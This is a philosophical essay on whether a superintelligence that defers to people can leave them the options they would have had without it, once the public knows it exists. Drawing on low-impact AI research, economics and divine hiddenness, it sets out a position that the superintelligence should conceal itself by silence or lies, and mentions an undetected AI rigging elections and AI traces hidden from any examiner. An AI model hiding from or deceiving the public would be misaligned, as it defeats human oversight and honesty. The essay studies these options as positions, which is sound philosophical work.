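# How public knowledge of a superintelligence changes the human options it is meant to leave alone

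## What a baseline is for, and why being known is a problem

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms human minds in nearly every field that people care about. This is essentially Nick Bostrom's definition from *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) adopts it. Much of the writing on superintelligence asks how to make one benevolent. Another question is what a benevolent one should do. One possible answer is that it should leave people the options they would have had if it had never existed, so that it does not choose their future for them.

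This answer becomes harder to apply once people know that the superintelligence exists. They may plan, invest and govern differently even if it never does anything, and their options are then no longer the ones they would otherwise have had. Can the superintelligence preserve the original options only by hiding or by counteracting people's reactions? If it did either, would it still be deferring to them? No single work appears to state the whole problem, but parts of it come from research on "low-impact" AI, formal measures of human power, the ethics of influencing choices and republican political theory.

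### Why anyone would want options that nobody designed

The main reason to want a baseline is that a sufficiently capable helper has no obviously neutral way to help. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) illustrates this with the example of a valet. (Corrigibility, roughly, means being helpful to a user while keeping the user in control.) An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to go through them all, so whichever pictures are on top will sway him. Even to make a representative selection, the valet has to decide what it should represent. The billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery.

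In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire decides to give to charity instead, but he has only vague ideas of what a good charity is and asks the valet to educate him. The valet could dwell on administrative costs, health or animals. Each focus would fit the old man's half-formed values but send the money to a different place. Banning lies and threats does not help much. Armstrong argues that if an AI can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, no list of forbidden techniques is complete, because the permitted ones produce the same results.

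A superintelligence that drew up a menu of options for humanity would be in the valet's position on a much larger scale. It would foresee, at least roughly, what people would pick from each menu, so choosing the menu would come close to choosing the future. Without the superintelligence, humanity's options would have come from geography, accident and the decisions of many people, none of whom foresaw the whole result.

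Options influence people even when nobody designed them. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, observes that nobody can avoid choice architecture, the arrangement of the setting in which people choose, and that nature and the weather also nudge people. So the most one can claim for the baseline is that nobody designed its influence, and even this is disputable. A superintelligence that can predict the results of the menus it offers can presumably also predict what would happen if it did not intervene. If it foresees that outcome and does not intervene, it has in a sense selected the outcome.

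The best reply is probably that it matters why the superintelligence keeps to the baseline. An executor decides to carry out a will but doesn't decide who inherits. A superintelligence that kept to the baseline whatever it contained would be in the same position, whereas one that looked ahead and kept to it only if it approved of the result would be choosing that result.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued instead that what matters is what the AI is trying to do. He could ask it what it wants from a conversation, and if it answered that it wants him to believe something, he could tell it to stop. An AI that dodged the question would have to keep telling lies that further questions might expose. Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead someone with truthful answers. If Christiano is right, an honest AI has much less need of a baseline. But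 his test depends on people being able to catch a bad answer, which is especially risky to rely on with a superintelligence.

### Options, deference and the choice of baseline

An option set is all the courses of action really open to a person or group, including those they don't choose. A villager who could leave has the option of leaving even if she stays all her life. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the term to a person's future options under an AI's influence. It argues that preserving those options requires attention to how the AI affects beliefs and preferences, because external circumstances only partly determine what a person can do next.

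Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a way to put a number on something close to this. They count goals rather than actions. For each goal *g* that a person might have, let *C* be the probability that she attains it, discounted for delay, given how she would act if she had that goal, how other people behave and what the AI does. Her power in bits is then

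log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Squaring favours reliability: a choice between two sure outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Somebody who can attain any of *n* goals for certain has log₂ *n* bits.

Heitzig and Potham's formula shows how a person's options can change even when the superintelligence does nothing. In an invented example, a woman has eight possible goals. She has already attained one, which is to carry on as she is, and she could attain any of the other seven for certain. Leaving delay aside, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Then her employer, her bank and her neighbours hear of a superintelligence and change their behaviour, and her chance of attaining each of the seven falls to one half. The sum drops from 8 to 2.75, and her power to about 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure so that it can account for what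 people know about the AI's actions and what they expect of one another.

Deference means letting people's judgement settle what happens to them because the judgement is theirs. A system that deferred only because people usually know best would stop once it knew better, and a superintelligence would nearly always know better. The value behind deference is autonomy, which *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and free of outside control.

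Deferring to people also requires deciding which version of them to defer to. In a comment under Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked whether an AI should answer to the user as he was at the start or as he is now, after the AI has influenced him. Christiano chose the present user, but Dai worried that the AI can change the user it answers to. A similar question arises here, because the baseline describes the options of people who have never heard of a superintelligence, while the people who are owed deference may know all about it.

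A baseline is the state of affairs against which one judges what a superintelligence has changed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that calling an action's impact low means comparing the world that contains the action with some default world, and that each of the obvious defaults has a flaw. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several defaults in simple simulations, where a software agent earned points for a task and lost them for disturbing its surroundings. One default was the world as it stood when the agent started. In a simulated restaurant with a conveyor belt, this default led the agent to take a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would be irreversible. An AI that keeps the world as it was therefore interferes with people who would change it.

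The natural fix is to compare the actual world with what it would have become if the agent had done nothing. Under that comparison, the agent leaves the customer to eat. But "done nothing" can mean two things. Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is present and takes a do-nothing action at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The difference does not matter in the simulated restaurant, because the customer behaves the same whether or not a robot is there. It matters a great deal among people who read the news, because knowing that the AI exists can change what they do even if it takes no action. The first baseline includes that change and the second does not.

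The never-existed baseline takes the stricter meaning, that nobody ever built the superintelligence, and adds that nobody believes anybody did. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to start, its designers would likely try again, and the world without an AI would then soon contain one. A usable baseline has to rule this out by stipulation, so it describes a slightly artificial world in which a civilisation could have built a superintelligence but never did.

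### Four worlds

Let *O*(*e*, *k*, *a*) be the set of options people have, where *e* is whether a superintelligence exists, *k* is what the public knows about it, and *a* is what it does. A zero for *e*, *k* or *a* means no superintelligence, no public knowledge of it, or no action by it, respectively. Four combinations of these values matter most.

| World | People's options |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence, and no belief in one | *O*(0, 0, 0), the never-existed baseline |
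| A superintelligence that is unknown and idle | *O*(1, 0, 0) |
| A superintelligence that is known and idle | *O*(1, 1, 0) |
| A superintelligence that is known and acts | *O*(1, 1, *a*) |

An idle superintelligence is one that could act in human affairs but never starts to. This differs from stopping halfway, as in the example Naiff and Goel repeat of a self-driving car that "does nothing" as it enters a bend, and crashes.

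The step from *O*(0, 0, 0) to *O*(1, 0, 0) should be small. An unknown, idle machine still uses electricity and takes up a building, but Armstrong and Levinstein expect effects of that size to be negligible compared with the consumption of a whole county. The step from *O*(1, 0, 0) to *O*(1, 1, 0) is the knowledge effect, which is the change in people's options that comes from knowing about the superintelligence, with its actions held fixed.

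Strictly, *k* measures belief, and people can believe in a superintelligence that does not exist. This gives a fifth combination, *O*(0, 1, 0). A convincing hoax could alter plans and institutions much as the truth would, until somebody exposed it. Even a superintelligence that kept its own secret perfectly might fail to hold *k* at zero, because people could believe false rumours. Treating *k* as all or nothing is also a simplification. Some people may know while others do not, and people who expect the superintelligence to stay idle forever will react differently from people who expect it to become active next year.

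### The problem in steps

With this notation the argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence that defers to people should leave them *O*(0, 0, 0). The comparison with a world in which the AI never ran is Armstrong and Levinstein's. The motive, that any menu of its own would be partly its own choice, extends Armstrong's argument about the valet.
2. A superintelligence that is unknown and idle leaves those options roughly as they were, so *O*(1, 0, 0) ≈ *O*(0, 0, 0). Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal depends on something like this.
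3. Public knowledge changes people's options even when the superintelligence does nothing, so *O*(1, 1, 0) differs from *O*(0, 0, 0). Armstrong and Levinstein come close to this when they warn that the bare news that an AI had done anything might affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. They offer it as a plausible worry and give no evidence for its size.
4. A superintelligence that is known and idle therefore does not preserve the baseline. To preserve it, the superintelligence must either keep *k* at zero or find some action *a* for which *O*(1, 1, *a*) ≈ *O*(0, 0, 0).
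5. So it must conceal itself, counteract people's reactions, or give up the never-existed baseline.

The third step is trivially true if any difference counts, because everything changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach, and remark that it hardly matters if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would have been. "Differs" therefore has to mean "differs in ways that people would care about", which makes the step a claim about magnitude that somebody could reasonably deny.

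Krakovna and colleagues compare a measure that penalises an agent only for the options it removes with one that also penalises it for the options it adds. Under the first measure, a superintelligence whose discovery opened new possibilities and closed none would incur no penalty. But the reason for wanting a baseline seems to apply to new options too, since adding an option is also a way of steering what people choose.

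Small-scale versions of concealment and counteraction already exist in the technical work. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing their AI in a box for an unusual purpose, to stop people from seeing that it is active, so that any visible effect comes from its decisions and none from its "mere existence". In the notation, they hold *k* fixed. Counteraction resembles what the low-impact literature calls offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues had an agent earn points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would have smashed it. When they judged the agent against a world in which it had done nothing, it collected the points and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in that world.

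*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats offsetting as desirable in some cases and undesirable in others. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries and ought to close it again. They add that undoing changes made long ago can do severe harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. People who have known about a superintelligence for a generation would have made such decisions.

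The three-way choice is awkward because the first step, wanting the baseline, was motivated by deference to people, but concealment manages what they believe and counteraction works against what they have decided to do about it. Five positions respond to different parts of the argument. The first is that knowledge alone changes people's options, which is a defense of the third step, on which every later step depends. The case for concealment is that a superintelligence can leave people's lives as they would have been by staying hidden. The case for counteraction is that it can let people know about it and cancel the effects of their knowing. The case for openness is that it should stay idle in full view, with *O*(1, 1, 0) accepted as the new baseline, because people who know the truth can make their own options out of it. The last position, which Sparrow draws from republican political theory,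 is that the problem is domination, meaning subjection to a power that could interfere at will, and that a superintelligence would bring this whether or not anyone knew it was there.

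## The case that knowledge alone changes people's options

The argument is that a superintelligence can change people's options even if it does nothing, because people respond to what they know as well as to what happens to them. By staying idle, it controls its own actions, but not what people do because they know about it.

### Separating knowledge from action

The total difference that a known and active superintelligence makes to people's options is *O*(1, 1, *a*) − *O*(0, 0, 0), which has three parts.

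| Part | Formula | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action effect | *O*(1, 1, *a*) − *O*(1, 1, 0) | What the superintelligence does, among people who know about it |
| Knowledge effect | *O*(1, 1, 0) − *O*(1, 0, 0) | What people do differently because they know about it |
| Hidden-existence effect | *O*(1, 0, 0) − *O*(0, 0, 0) | The physical presence of a machine that nobody knows about |

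The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts add up to the whole. Because option sets are not numbers, the minus sign here means comparing two worlds one option at a time. An option scores +1 if it exists only in the world to the left of the minus sign, −1 if it exists only in the world to the right, and 0 if it exists in both or neither. For each option, the scores for the parts add up exactly to the score for the whole. For example, if people lose an option when they hear of the superintelligence and regain it when the superintelligence acts, its scores are −1 and +1, which sum to 0.

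An idle superintelligence has *a* = 0, which makes the action effect zero by definition. Idleness does nothing to the other two parts.

The hidden-existence effect is not quite zero, since even the waste heat of an unknown machine could in principle alter the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with effects like this by asking what anybody could have predicted beforehand. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. Partly because of what he ate, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They do not count this as a high impact, because any small thing could have swung an election that close. Many effects of public knowledge, unlike those of waste heat, have a predictable direction. For example, fewer people will probably spend decades learning to do what a machine could do in an afternoon.

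The knowledge effect does not depend on whether the machine exists. People who believed an unexposed hoax would have the same evidence, and therefore the same reasons for acting, as people living alongside a real but idle superintelligence, so *O*(0, 1, 0) ≈ *O*(1, 1, 0).

### Why a policy of doing nothing still has effects

The economist Robert Lucas described a similar problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the use of statistical models to compare government policies. The equations in these models describe people's past behaviour, which depended partly on what they expected. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so the old equations stop holding.

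In Lucas's simplest example, a person spends a fixed share of the income he expects to have over the long run. In the past, he had to guess from each year's earnings whether a rise would last, so his spending followed his income only gradually. He then learns that he will receive a permanent, fixed yearly supplement. He raises his spending at once, but an equation based on his past behaviour predicts a slow increase. The prediction eventually matches his spending if the supplement is fixed, but generally never does if the supplement grows each year.

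Lucas's example of an investment tax credit, which pays firms part of the price of new equipment, is closer to an idle superintelligence. He considers an economy in which the credit comes and goes. In a year when the credit is zero, the government pays nothing, just as if the credit had never existed. But firms know that the credit may return next year, which would make new machines cheaper and lower the resale value of the machines they already own. So they want less equipment now than they would if they expected the credit to stay at zero forever.

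Lucas's model also suggests how large this effect could be. Let *r* be the cost of capital, *δ* the rate at which equipment wears out, and *q* the chance that a credit now at zero returns next year. A credit that firms believe to be permanent raises the capital they want in proportion to *r* + *δ*. The prospect of a credit lowers it in proportion to *q*(1 − *δ*), with the same constant. Lucas uses *r* = 0.14 and *δ* = 0.15, and in one case the credit stays off for five years on average, so *q* = 0.2. The two expressions then equal 0.29 and 0.17. By this arithmetic, the prospect of a credit that no firm is receiving lowers the desired stock of capital by more than half as much as a permanent credit would raise it.

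Lucas concludes that a policy affects the economy both through what the government does and through the changed behaviour of people who understand the policy. These correspond to the action effect and the knowledge effect. An idle superintelligence is like the tax credit in a year when it stands at zero. How people managed their affairs before they knew about the superintelligence is weak evidence of how they will manage them afterwards.

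The analogy gives a reason to expect a change, but not its size. Lucas thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out how firms had responded to an American tax credit of 1962, because the policy was new and doing so meant inferring what rule the firms thought the government was following. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence. Lucas did expect people's responses to be easier to forecast when a policy follows a rule that everyone has discussed and understood. A public rule of permanent idleness might therefore make the knowledge effect more predictable, but would not remove it.

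### Five ways in which knowledge changes behaviour

People who expect rescue tend to take more risks. Economists call a similar pattern among insured people moral hazard. Imagine a town on a flood plain that pays for its levee with a local tax. When the residents learn of a benevolent superintelligence, many reason that it would be unlikely to let them drown, and they vote to abolish the tax. The levee decays, and the superintelligence does nothing to protect the town. A household that never believed in rescue cannot maintain a levee by itself, so it has lost the option of living safely there.

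Work may also lose its point if a machine could do it immediately. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls that the polar explorer Roald Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship in 1926, when the skis and dogsleds of the previous decade were already outdated. Anyone could still have set out on skis, but the journey would no longer have been the same achievement.

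The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and population centres. Its human citizens live in comfort and justify their lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky argues that the Minds' mere presence is a problem, even without any meddling, because helping others can hardly justify a person's existence if a Mind could do it better and faster. He asks whether people would not prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around.

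This argument is weaker for an idle superintelligence than either example suggests, because the Minds do act and airships did fly to the pole. An idle superintelligence cures nobody, so a chemist who develops a malaria vaccine will save as many lives as she would have otherwise. The argument is more convincing for work such as pure mathematics, where much of the satisfaction comes from discovering something nobody could have told you. Still, even the chemist may find it hard to give thirty years to the vaccine if she knows that the superintelligence could develop it in an afternoon and that her work is needed only because it won't.

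People may also try to please the superintelligence, or to avoid provoking it. Suppose a parliament considers a law requiring the machine's builders to keep a way to switch it off. Nobody knows whether the superintelligence would mind, but some members withdraw their support in case it does. No party puts the proposal in its manifesto, so voters who want the law have nobody to vote for. Sparrow connects this kind of eagerness to please with domination, but voters lose the option whether or not it amounts to domination.

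Fear of provoking the superintelligence could also give people options. A dictator might call off an invasion, leaving his neighbours freer than they would have been. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* objected that the humans of the Culture need the Minds for a similar reason, to protect them from people who would seize power. But people would not have this protection if the superintelligence had never existed, so it counts as a departure from that baseline even though most people would welcome it.

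Factions may invoke the superintelligence or petition it. Two countries that quarrel over a river would otherwise have to settle the dispute or live with it. Now each can appeal to the superintelligence and claim that a superior intellect would favour its own proposal. The appeals go unanswered, but they still affect the bargaining. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) explains why, drawing on Thomas Schelling's work showing that having fewer options can be an advantage in a negotiation. A union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut is in a stronger position than one who is free to offer it. Similarly, a minister loses an advantage when she can no longer tell the hard-liners in her own party that there is nobody else to turn to. She has to explain why she is signing a treaty without appealing to the superintelligence first.

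Velleman takes another example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. The night cashier in a shop would rather not be able to open the safe, because that ability makes him a target for robbers. Engineers who seem able to pass on a petition to the superintelligence would be in the same position, and could expect bribes and threats even if the machine ignored every message.

Finally, people may read the superintelligence's silence as approval. Suppose that a government plans to release genetically modified mosquitoes, and that the public sees a 20% chance of disaster. People also believe that a benevolent superintelligence would warn them of nine disasters in ten and would never object to a safe plan. It gives no warning. By Bayes' rule, they should now put the chance of disaster at

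(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

If the superintelligence in fact stays silent whatever happens, its silence carries no information and the chance is still 20%. Anyone who wants a small trial first must now argue against what looks like an endorsement. The superintelligence cannot easily correct the mistake, because warning people about the mosquitoes would be an action, and so, strictly, would announcing that its silence means nothing.

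The size of the mistake depends on how likely people think the superintelligence is to issue a warning. If they think there is only a one in ten chance that it would ever issue warnings, the apparent risk falls from 20% to about 18.5%. If they are certain that it never will, the apparent risk stays at 20%. Similarly, expecting rescue from the superintelligence, trying to please it and sending it petitions make sense only if it might act. In Lucas's model, too, the effect of an idle credit disappears when *q* is zero.

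Most of the knowledge effect therefore depends on doubt about whether the idleness will last. This is probably the best point to attack in the position. A defender can reply that such doubt would be hard to remove, since a superintelligence that has been idle for fifty years could still act tomorrow. Work could also lose its point without this doubt, because people may be discouraged by what the superintelligence could do even if they are certain that it never will.

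### Whether only choices change

An objector could accept all of this and say that the knowledge changes what people choose, not what they can choose. Nobody has stopped the chemist from working on her vaccine or the minister from signing her treaty. If the aim is to leave people their original options, the superintelligence has succeeded, and what people do with those options is up to them.

One person's options depend on other people's choices, which is a problem for this objection. For example, a region might have 1,000 young people about to choose a career.

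| Career they would enter | No superintelligence, and no belief in one | A superintelligence that is known and idle |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 300 | 180 |
| Teaching | 200 | 200 |
| Other work | 500 | 620 |

The region has one training programme for medical researchers, and it needs at least 200 entrants to cover its costs. With 300 applicants it runs comfortably, but with 180 it closes. A young woman who ignores the superintelligence and wants to be a medical researcher as much as ever then loses that option, as do the other 179 applicants and anyone among the remaining 820 who might later have changed their mind. If she could previously have entered any of the three kinds of work for certain, her loss on Heitzig and Potham's measure is log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.6 bits. The superintelligence did nothing to her, and the 120 people who turned away from research did not mean to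 take anything from her.

The example depends on applications falling below the threshold. If 210 people had still applied, the programme would have survived, and the objector would have been right that only choices had changed. A cheaper programme for 180 students might also open later, which would make the loss temporary. But many options need a minimum number of participants. The levee needed enough taxpayers, and the law on switching off the machine needed enough supporters in parliament.

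The philosopher Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses a similar loss outside AI. A man has built his life around family farming, and market pressures drive family farms out of business. Nobody forbids him to farm, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Wall points out that most people form their plans against a background of options that their society's practices provide. He calls the options a person needs to continue the life she has chosen "vital options". They differ from person to person because they depend on each person's existing commitments. By this standard, a student halfway through the programme when it closes loses more than a school-leaver who was thinking of applying.

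The farmer has an interest in keeping his farm, but Wall does not conclude that he has a right to keep it. An interest supports a claim on other people only if it is important enough to justify the burden on them. Likewise, the young woman may have lost an option without anyone wronging her. Her loss is still enough for the argument here, which is only that an idle superintelligence does not leave people the options they would have had without it.

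The 120 who turned away did so while the programme was still open, so in the plainest sense they lost nothing by their own decision. But Wall holds that the quality of an option set depends partly on how its options look to the person who has them, and that a set containing nothing that engages her does not serve her autonomy, however good the options really are. If research stopped seeming worthwhile to the 120, their options became worse for them even though they remained open. Someone who cares only about which options are available can reject this view, but must still accept that the young woman lost something.

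Velleman's answer to the objection is more radical. He argues that even the options people keep are no longer the same. If you invite somebody to dinner, he can still come or stay away, but he can no longer stay away without refusing you. Velleman's own subject is euthanasia, and he argues that patients with a recognised right to die can no longer stay alive by default. Other people will see their survival as a choice and may expect them to justify it. He thinks this can harm patients even if every one of them chooses what is best for him. Applied to a superintelligence, the argument would be that a mayor who plans a hospital herself is now also choosing not to ask the superintelligence. If the hospital turns out badly, voters may blame her for not asking.

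The cases are not quite parallel, because an idle superintelligence has not invited anyone to ask it anything. But Velleman does not always require a real offer, since he thinks that being seen to have an option often causes the harm. A more serious difficulty is that his argument distinguishes options very finely. If planning a hospital and planning one without asking the superintelligence are different options, then almost any news changes almost everyone's options, and it is hardly worth saying that news of a superintelligence does so. The training programme is better evidence because, on any reasonable way of counting options, a career in medical research was available and now is not.

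The objector can also reply that a false rumour about researchers' pay could have closed the programme, and nobody would think that the region then had to be restored to some original condition. This is true, and it shows that the knowledge effect is not a special kind of harm. The effect matters here because the baseline is a world without a superintelligence. Anyone who wants people to have the options of that world has to count every significant change that results from the superintelligence, including changes that would be unremarkable if they had another cause.

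### When the baseline should begin

In the examples so far, people react when they learn that a superintelligence exists, but they may react earlier. The firms in Lucas's example hold back because they expect a credit that has not yet arrived. Somebody who expects a superintelligence in fifteen years has a reason not to start ten years of medical training today, and the training programme could close before anyone has built a superintelligence. At that point *e* would still be zero, but people's options would already differ from *O*(0, 0, 0) because they expect a superintelligence.

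This makes it hard to say when the baseline, an imagined history without a superintelligence, should diverge from real history. Suppose the public begins to expect a superintelligence in year 0, the training programme closes as a result in year 10, and the builders switch the machine on in year 15.

If the two histories diverge in year 15, the programme is already closed in both, so a superintelligence that kept to this baseline would leave it closed. The closure would not count as part of the knowledge effect, even though people's beliefs about superintelligence caused it.

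Armstrong and Levinstein use a late baseline of this kind. Their AI starts when a signal passes along a wire that runs through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The baseline is the world in which the gas blocks it. The designers have built the AI and are almost certain that it will start, so the baseline world contains all the preparations that anyone has made for it. Those preparations hardly matter for an AI with a modest task that few people have heard of, but they matter much more for a superintelligence that the whole world has been expecting.

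If the two histories diverge in year 0 instead, the closure does count. But the baseline then includes fifteen years that never happened, and somebody has to specify what they were like, including why nobody expected a superintelligence. Research might have stalled, governments might have banned it, or a war might have destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Each of these would leave people with different options.

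Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that there are two ways to work out what the world would be like with the AI off. The first asks what the world is probably like given that the AI is off, and the second asks what would have followed if the AI had been off and as little else as possible had been different. They use the first for simplicity, and with a random gas the answers should be much the same. For a superintelligence that nobody ever built, the answers could be very different, because if all we know about an advanced civilisation is that it never built one, a catastrophe is a fairly plausible explanation. People who want to preserve human options don't mean the options of a catastrophe's survivors. The baseline must therefore be a world much like the real one but without the expectation of superintelligence, and deciding what else to hold fixed takes judgement.

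An early date also makes it unclear who is in the baseline. If the parents of a girl born in year 5 had never heard of superintelligence, they might have moved to another city or had a child at a different time, and she might never have been born. The baseline would then contain no options for her. One could give her the options of a typical person her age in the baseline world, but this is a different promise from the original one.

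There is also no obvious day to start the baseline, because expectations spread gradually. Some readers of Bostrom's 2014 book may have changed their plans long before most people had thought about the matter. A compromise would be to start the baseline when expectations first began to close options that many people cared about, but someone would have to trace each closure to its cause.

Anticipation also limits what secrecy could achieve. If a superintelligence hid itself from the moment it started in year 15, people would already have spent fifteen years preparing for it. They would go on expecting one, and the training programme would still be closed.

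## The case for keeping the superintelligence hidden

If public knowledge of a superintelligence changes people's options, the simplest way to prevent this is to conceal its existence, by silence or by lies. If concealment succeeds and the superintelligence also stays idle, people have *O*(1, 0, 0), which is very close to the never-existed baseline. The training programme stays open, the town keeps paying for its levee, and ministers sign treaties without first appealing to the superintelligence.

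A defender can add that hiding interferes with people less than the alternatives do. People who have never heard of the superintelligence cannot react to it, so it does not have to undo anyone's decisions or give up the baseline.

Nobody seems to have argued for hiding a superintelligence from humanity on these grounds. The nearest arguments come from researchers on low-impact AI, who define what it would mean for an AI to leave no trace, and from philosophers of religion, who have long asked whether a good and overwhelmingly powerful being must stay hidden for people to be free.

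### An AI that leaves no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote about safety. They worried that a powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as filtering spam, might achieve it by shutting down the internet. They therefore have the AI maximise

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures its success at the goal, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and *μ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. They do not propose deceiving humanity to protect its autonomy. But one of their definitions of *R* is useful to somebody who does.

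This definition counts an AI as low-impact if nobody could later detect that it had run. Armstrong and Levinstein compare such an AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. If we cannot tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact. Similarly, the world should look the same, perhaps fifty years later, as it would have if the AI had never been turned on.

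An ideal examiner with complete data might always find some difference between a world where the AI ran and one where it didn't. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore measure how faint the AI's traces are by how much of the data the examiner would need to see. They imagine revealing the future world to the examiner a little at a time, in random pieces, until the evidence is ten times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other. If each 1% of the data multiplies the odds that the AI ran by 1.5, the examiner needs 6% of the data, because 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4. If each 1% multiplies the odds by only 1.05, the examiner needs 48%.

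In an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong applies the idea to a superintelligence that people ask to aim a laser at an approaching comet. If the press filmed the AI being turned on, the future would be full of evidence that it had run. So he puts it in a closed room, wipes its mind after an hour and shakes the room vigorously. The room is meant to give the AI "the option of pretending it never existed", not to confine it, since the AI has tools that would let it do whatever it likes. As in his paper with Levinstein, Armstrong worries that news of the AI could itself have a massive effect.

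These proposals use a nonhuman examiner. Armstrong chooses a hypothetical, smarter version of the AI because the AI itself might be able to hide its impact from every human. Keeping a superintelligence secret from the public is a much weaker requirement. A superintelligence that only had to go unnoticed could rig elections for decades, and people would then have *O*(1, 0, *a*), the options of a world with an unknown but active superintelligence. Hiding it removes the knowledge effect, but the action effect remains unless it is also idle. The defender of concealment therefore needs the superintelligence to be both hidden and idle, and the public cannot check either condition.

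Even Armstrong's stricter test permits some interference, because it measures only what remains after fifty years. He suggests that a low-impact AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways that leave no detectable evidence. An effect that disappears within fifty years can also last for someone's whole career. A superintelligence that wanted to preserve people's options would have to leave those options alone for the whole period, not just restore the world by the end of it.

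### Why a good God might hide

Philosophers of religion debate why God might stay hidden. J. L. Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God would not allow reasonable nonbelief, since people can hardly have a relationship with someone they do not believe in. As Lovering (2004) explains in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, the argument concludes that no perfectly loving God exists, because reasonable nonbelief does occur. A common reply is that God must stay hidden to leave people free.

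Kant makes an early version of this argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He argues that if people were as certain of God and eternity as they are of what they see, they would keep the moral law, but mostly from fear, occasionally from hope and never from duty. Their actions would therefore have no moral worth. Kant compares the result to a puppet show, in which the figures make the right gestures but have no life in them.

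John Hick calls the gap in people's knowledge "epistemic distance". Jones (2021) explains in *Four Types of Divine Hiddenness of God* that, on this view, robust free will requires some degree of divine hiddenness. Richard Swinburne is more explicit about motives. According to Paytas (2019) in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, Swinburne thinks that clear awareness of a just and all-powerful God would overwhelm any temptation to do wrong, unless God also altered basic human desires. People would then lose the freedom to choose between right and wrong, which Swinburne considers worse than going without the benefits of knowing God.

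Michael Murray gives the most detailed account of how knowledge could take away freedom. He compares it to a robbery, in which a man with a gun at his back could refuse to hand over his money, but not reasonably. By the definition Lovering quotes, a threat coerces someone into an action when it produces a desire so strong that he could not reasonably do anything else. Murray thinks clear knowledge of heaven and hell would do the same to at least some people. They would then have no real choice between good and evil, and so could not develop a character for which they were responsible.

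Three factors determine how much a threat compels someone. The first is threat strength, or how harmful the person thinks the consequences would be. The second is threat imminence, or how strongly he expects them to follow. The third is what Murray calls "wantonness", the person's tendency to disregard his own well-being when threatened. In a lecture, the philosopher Spiegel explains that Murray divides imminence into three kinds: how probable the consequences are, how soon they would come, and how clear the threat is.

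Hiding would help because eternal punishment is about as strong as a threat can be, and most people are not indifferent enough to ignore it. *One Kind of Response to Divine Hiddenness* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Murray concludes that God has to make the threat less imminent, and does so by leaving its existence ambiguous.

### Whether knowledge would really coerce

Schellenberg's main objection is that people with a firm belief in God still do wrong. The apostle Paul had little doubt that God existed and still found himself capable of sin. Swinburne replied that believers like Paul can commit minor ("venial") sins but not grave ("mortal") ones. As Paytas says, this concedes a great deal, because awareness of God would then leave much of the ability to do wrong intact. The behaviour of very confident believers is evidence about how people with knowledge would behave, although faith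 is not knowledge and perhaps only knowledge would rule out sin.

The objection is less damaging to Murray because he claims only that some people would be coerced, and one apostle who could still sin does not refute that. But his claim leaves open how many people would lose their freedom, and whether protecting them would justify hiding God from everyone else.

Schellenberg also argues that people could go on developing morally even if they could no longer do wrong, because they would still have to learn to do right for the right reason. Paytas disagrees, and offers a different reading of Kant in support. On this reading, people with knowledge of God could still do wrong, but they could never see a right action as a genuine sacrifice, because they would expect God to reward it.

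Kant's example is a man who claims that he cannot control his lust, but admits that he would if a gallows stood outside the house where he meant to satisfy it. Kant then has him imagine a prince ordering him to slander an innocent man or die on the same gallows. The man cannbe sure what he would do, but he has to admit that he could refuse. By considering a case where he might die for doing his duty, he discovers that he is free. Paytas argues that he could not discover this if he knew that God would compensate him. Eric Watkins, another Kant scholar, had objected that people may be able to act from duty even when it coincides with their interests. Paytas can accept this for particular occasions, but he denies that people could learn to act from duty if the two always seemed to coincide.

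Lovering thinks hiding does the same kind of harm as revelation. He imagines a man, Smith, who consistently does good things but believes, through no fault of his own, that they are morally neutral. Smith does not become a better person by doing them, because he never intends to do good. Some people conclude from God's hiddenness that there is no God, and from this that nothing is right or wrong. If they are mistaken, they are in Smith's position, and God's hiding has deprived them of the moral development it was supposed to protect.

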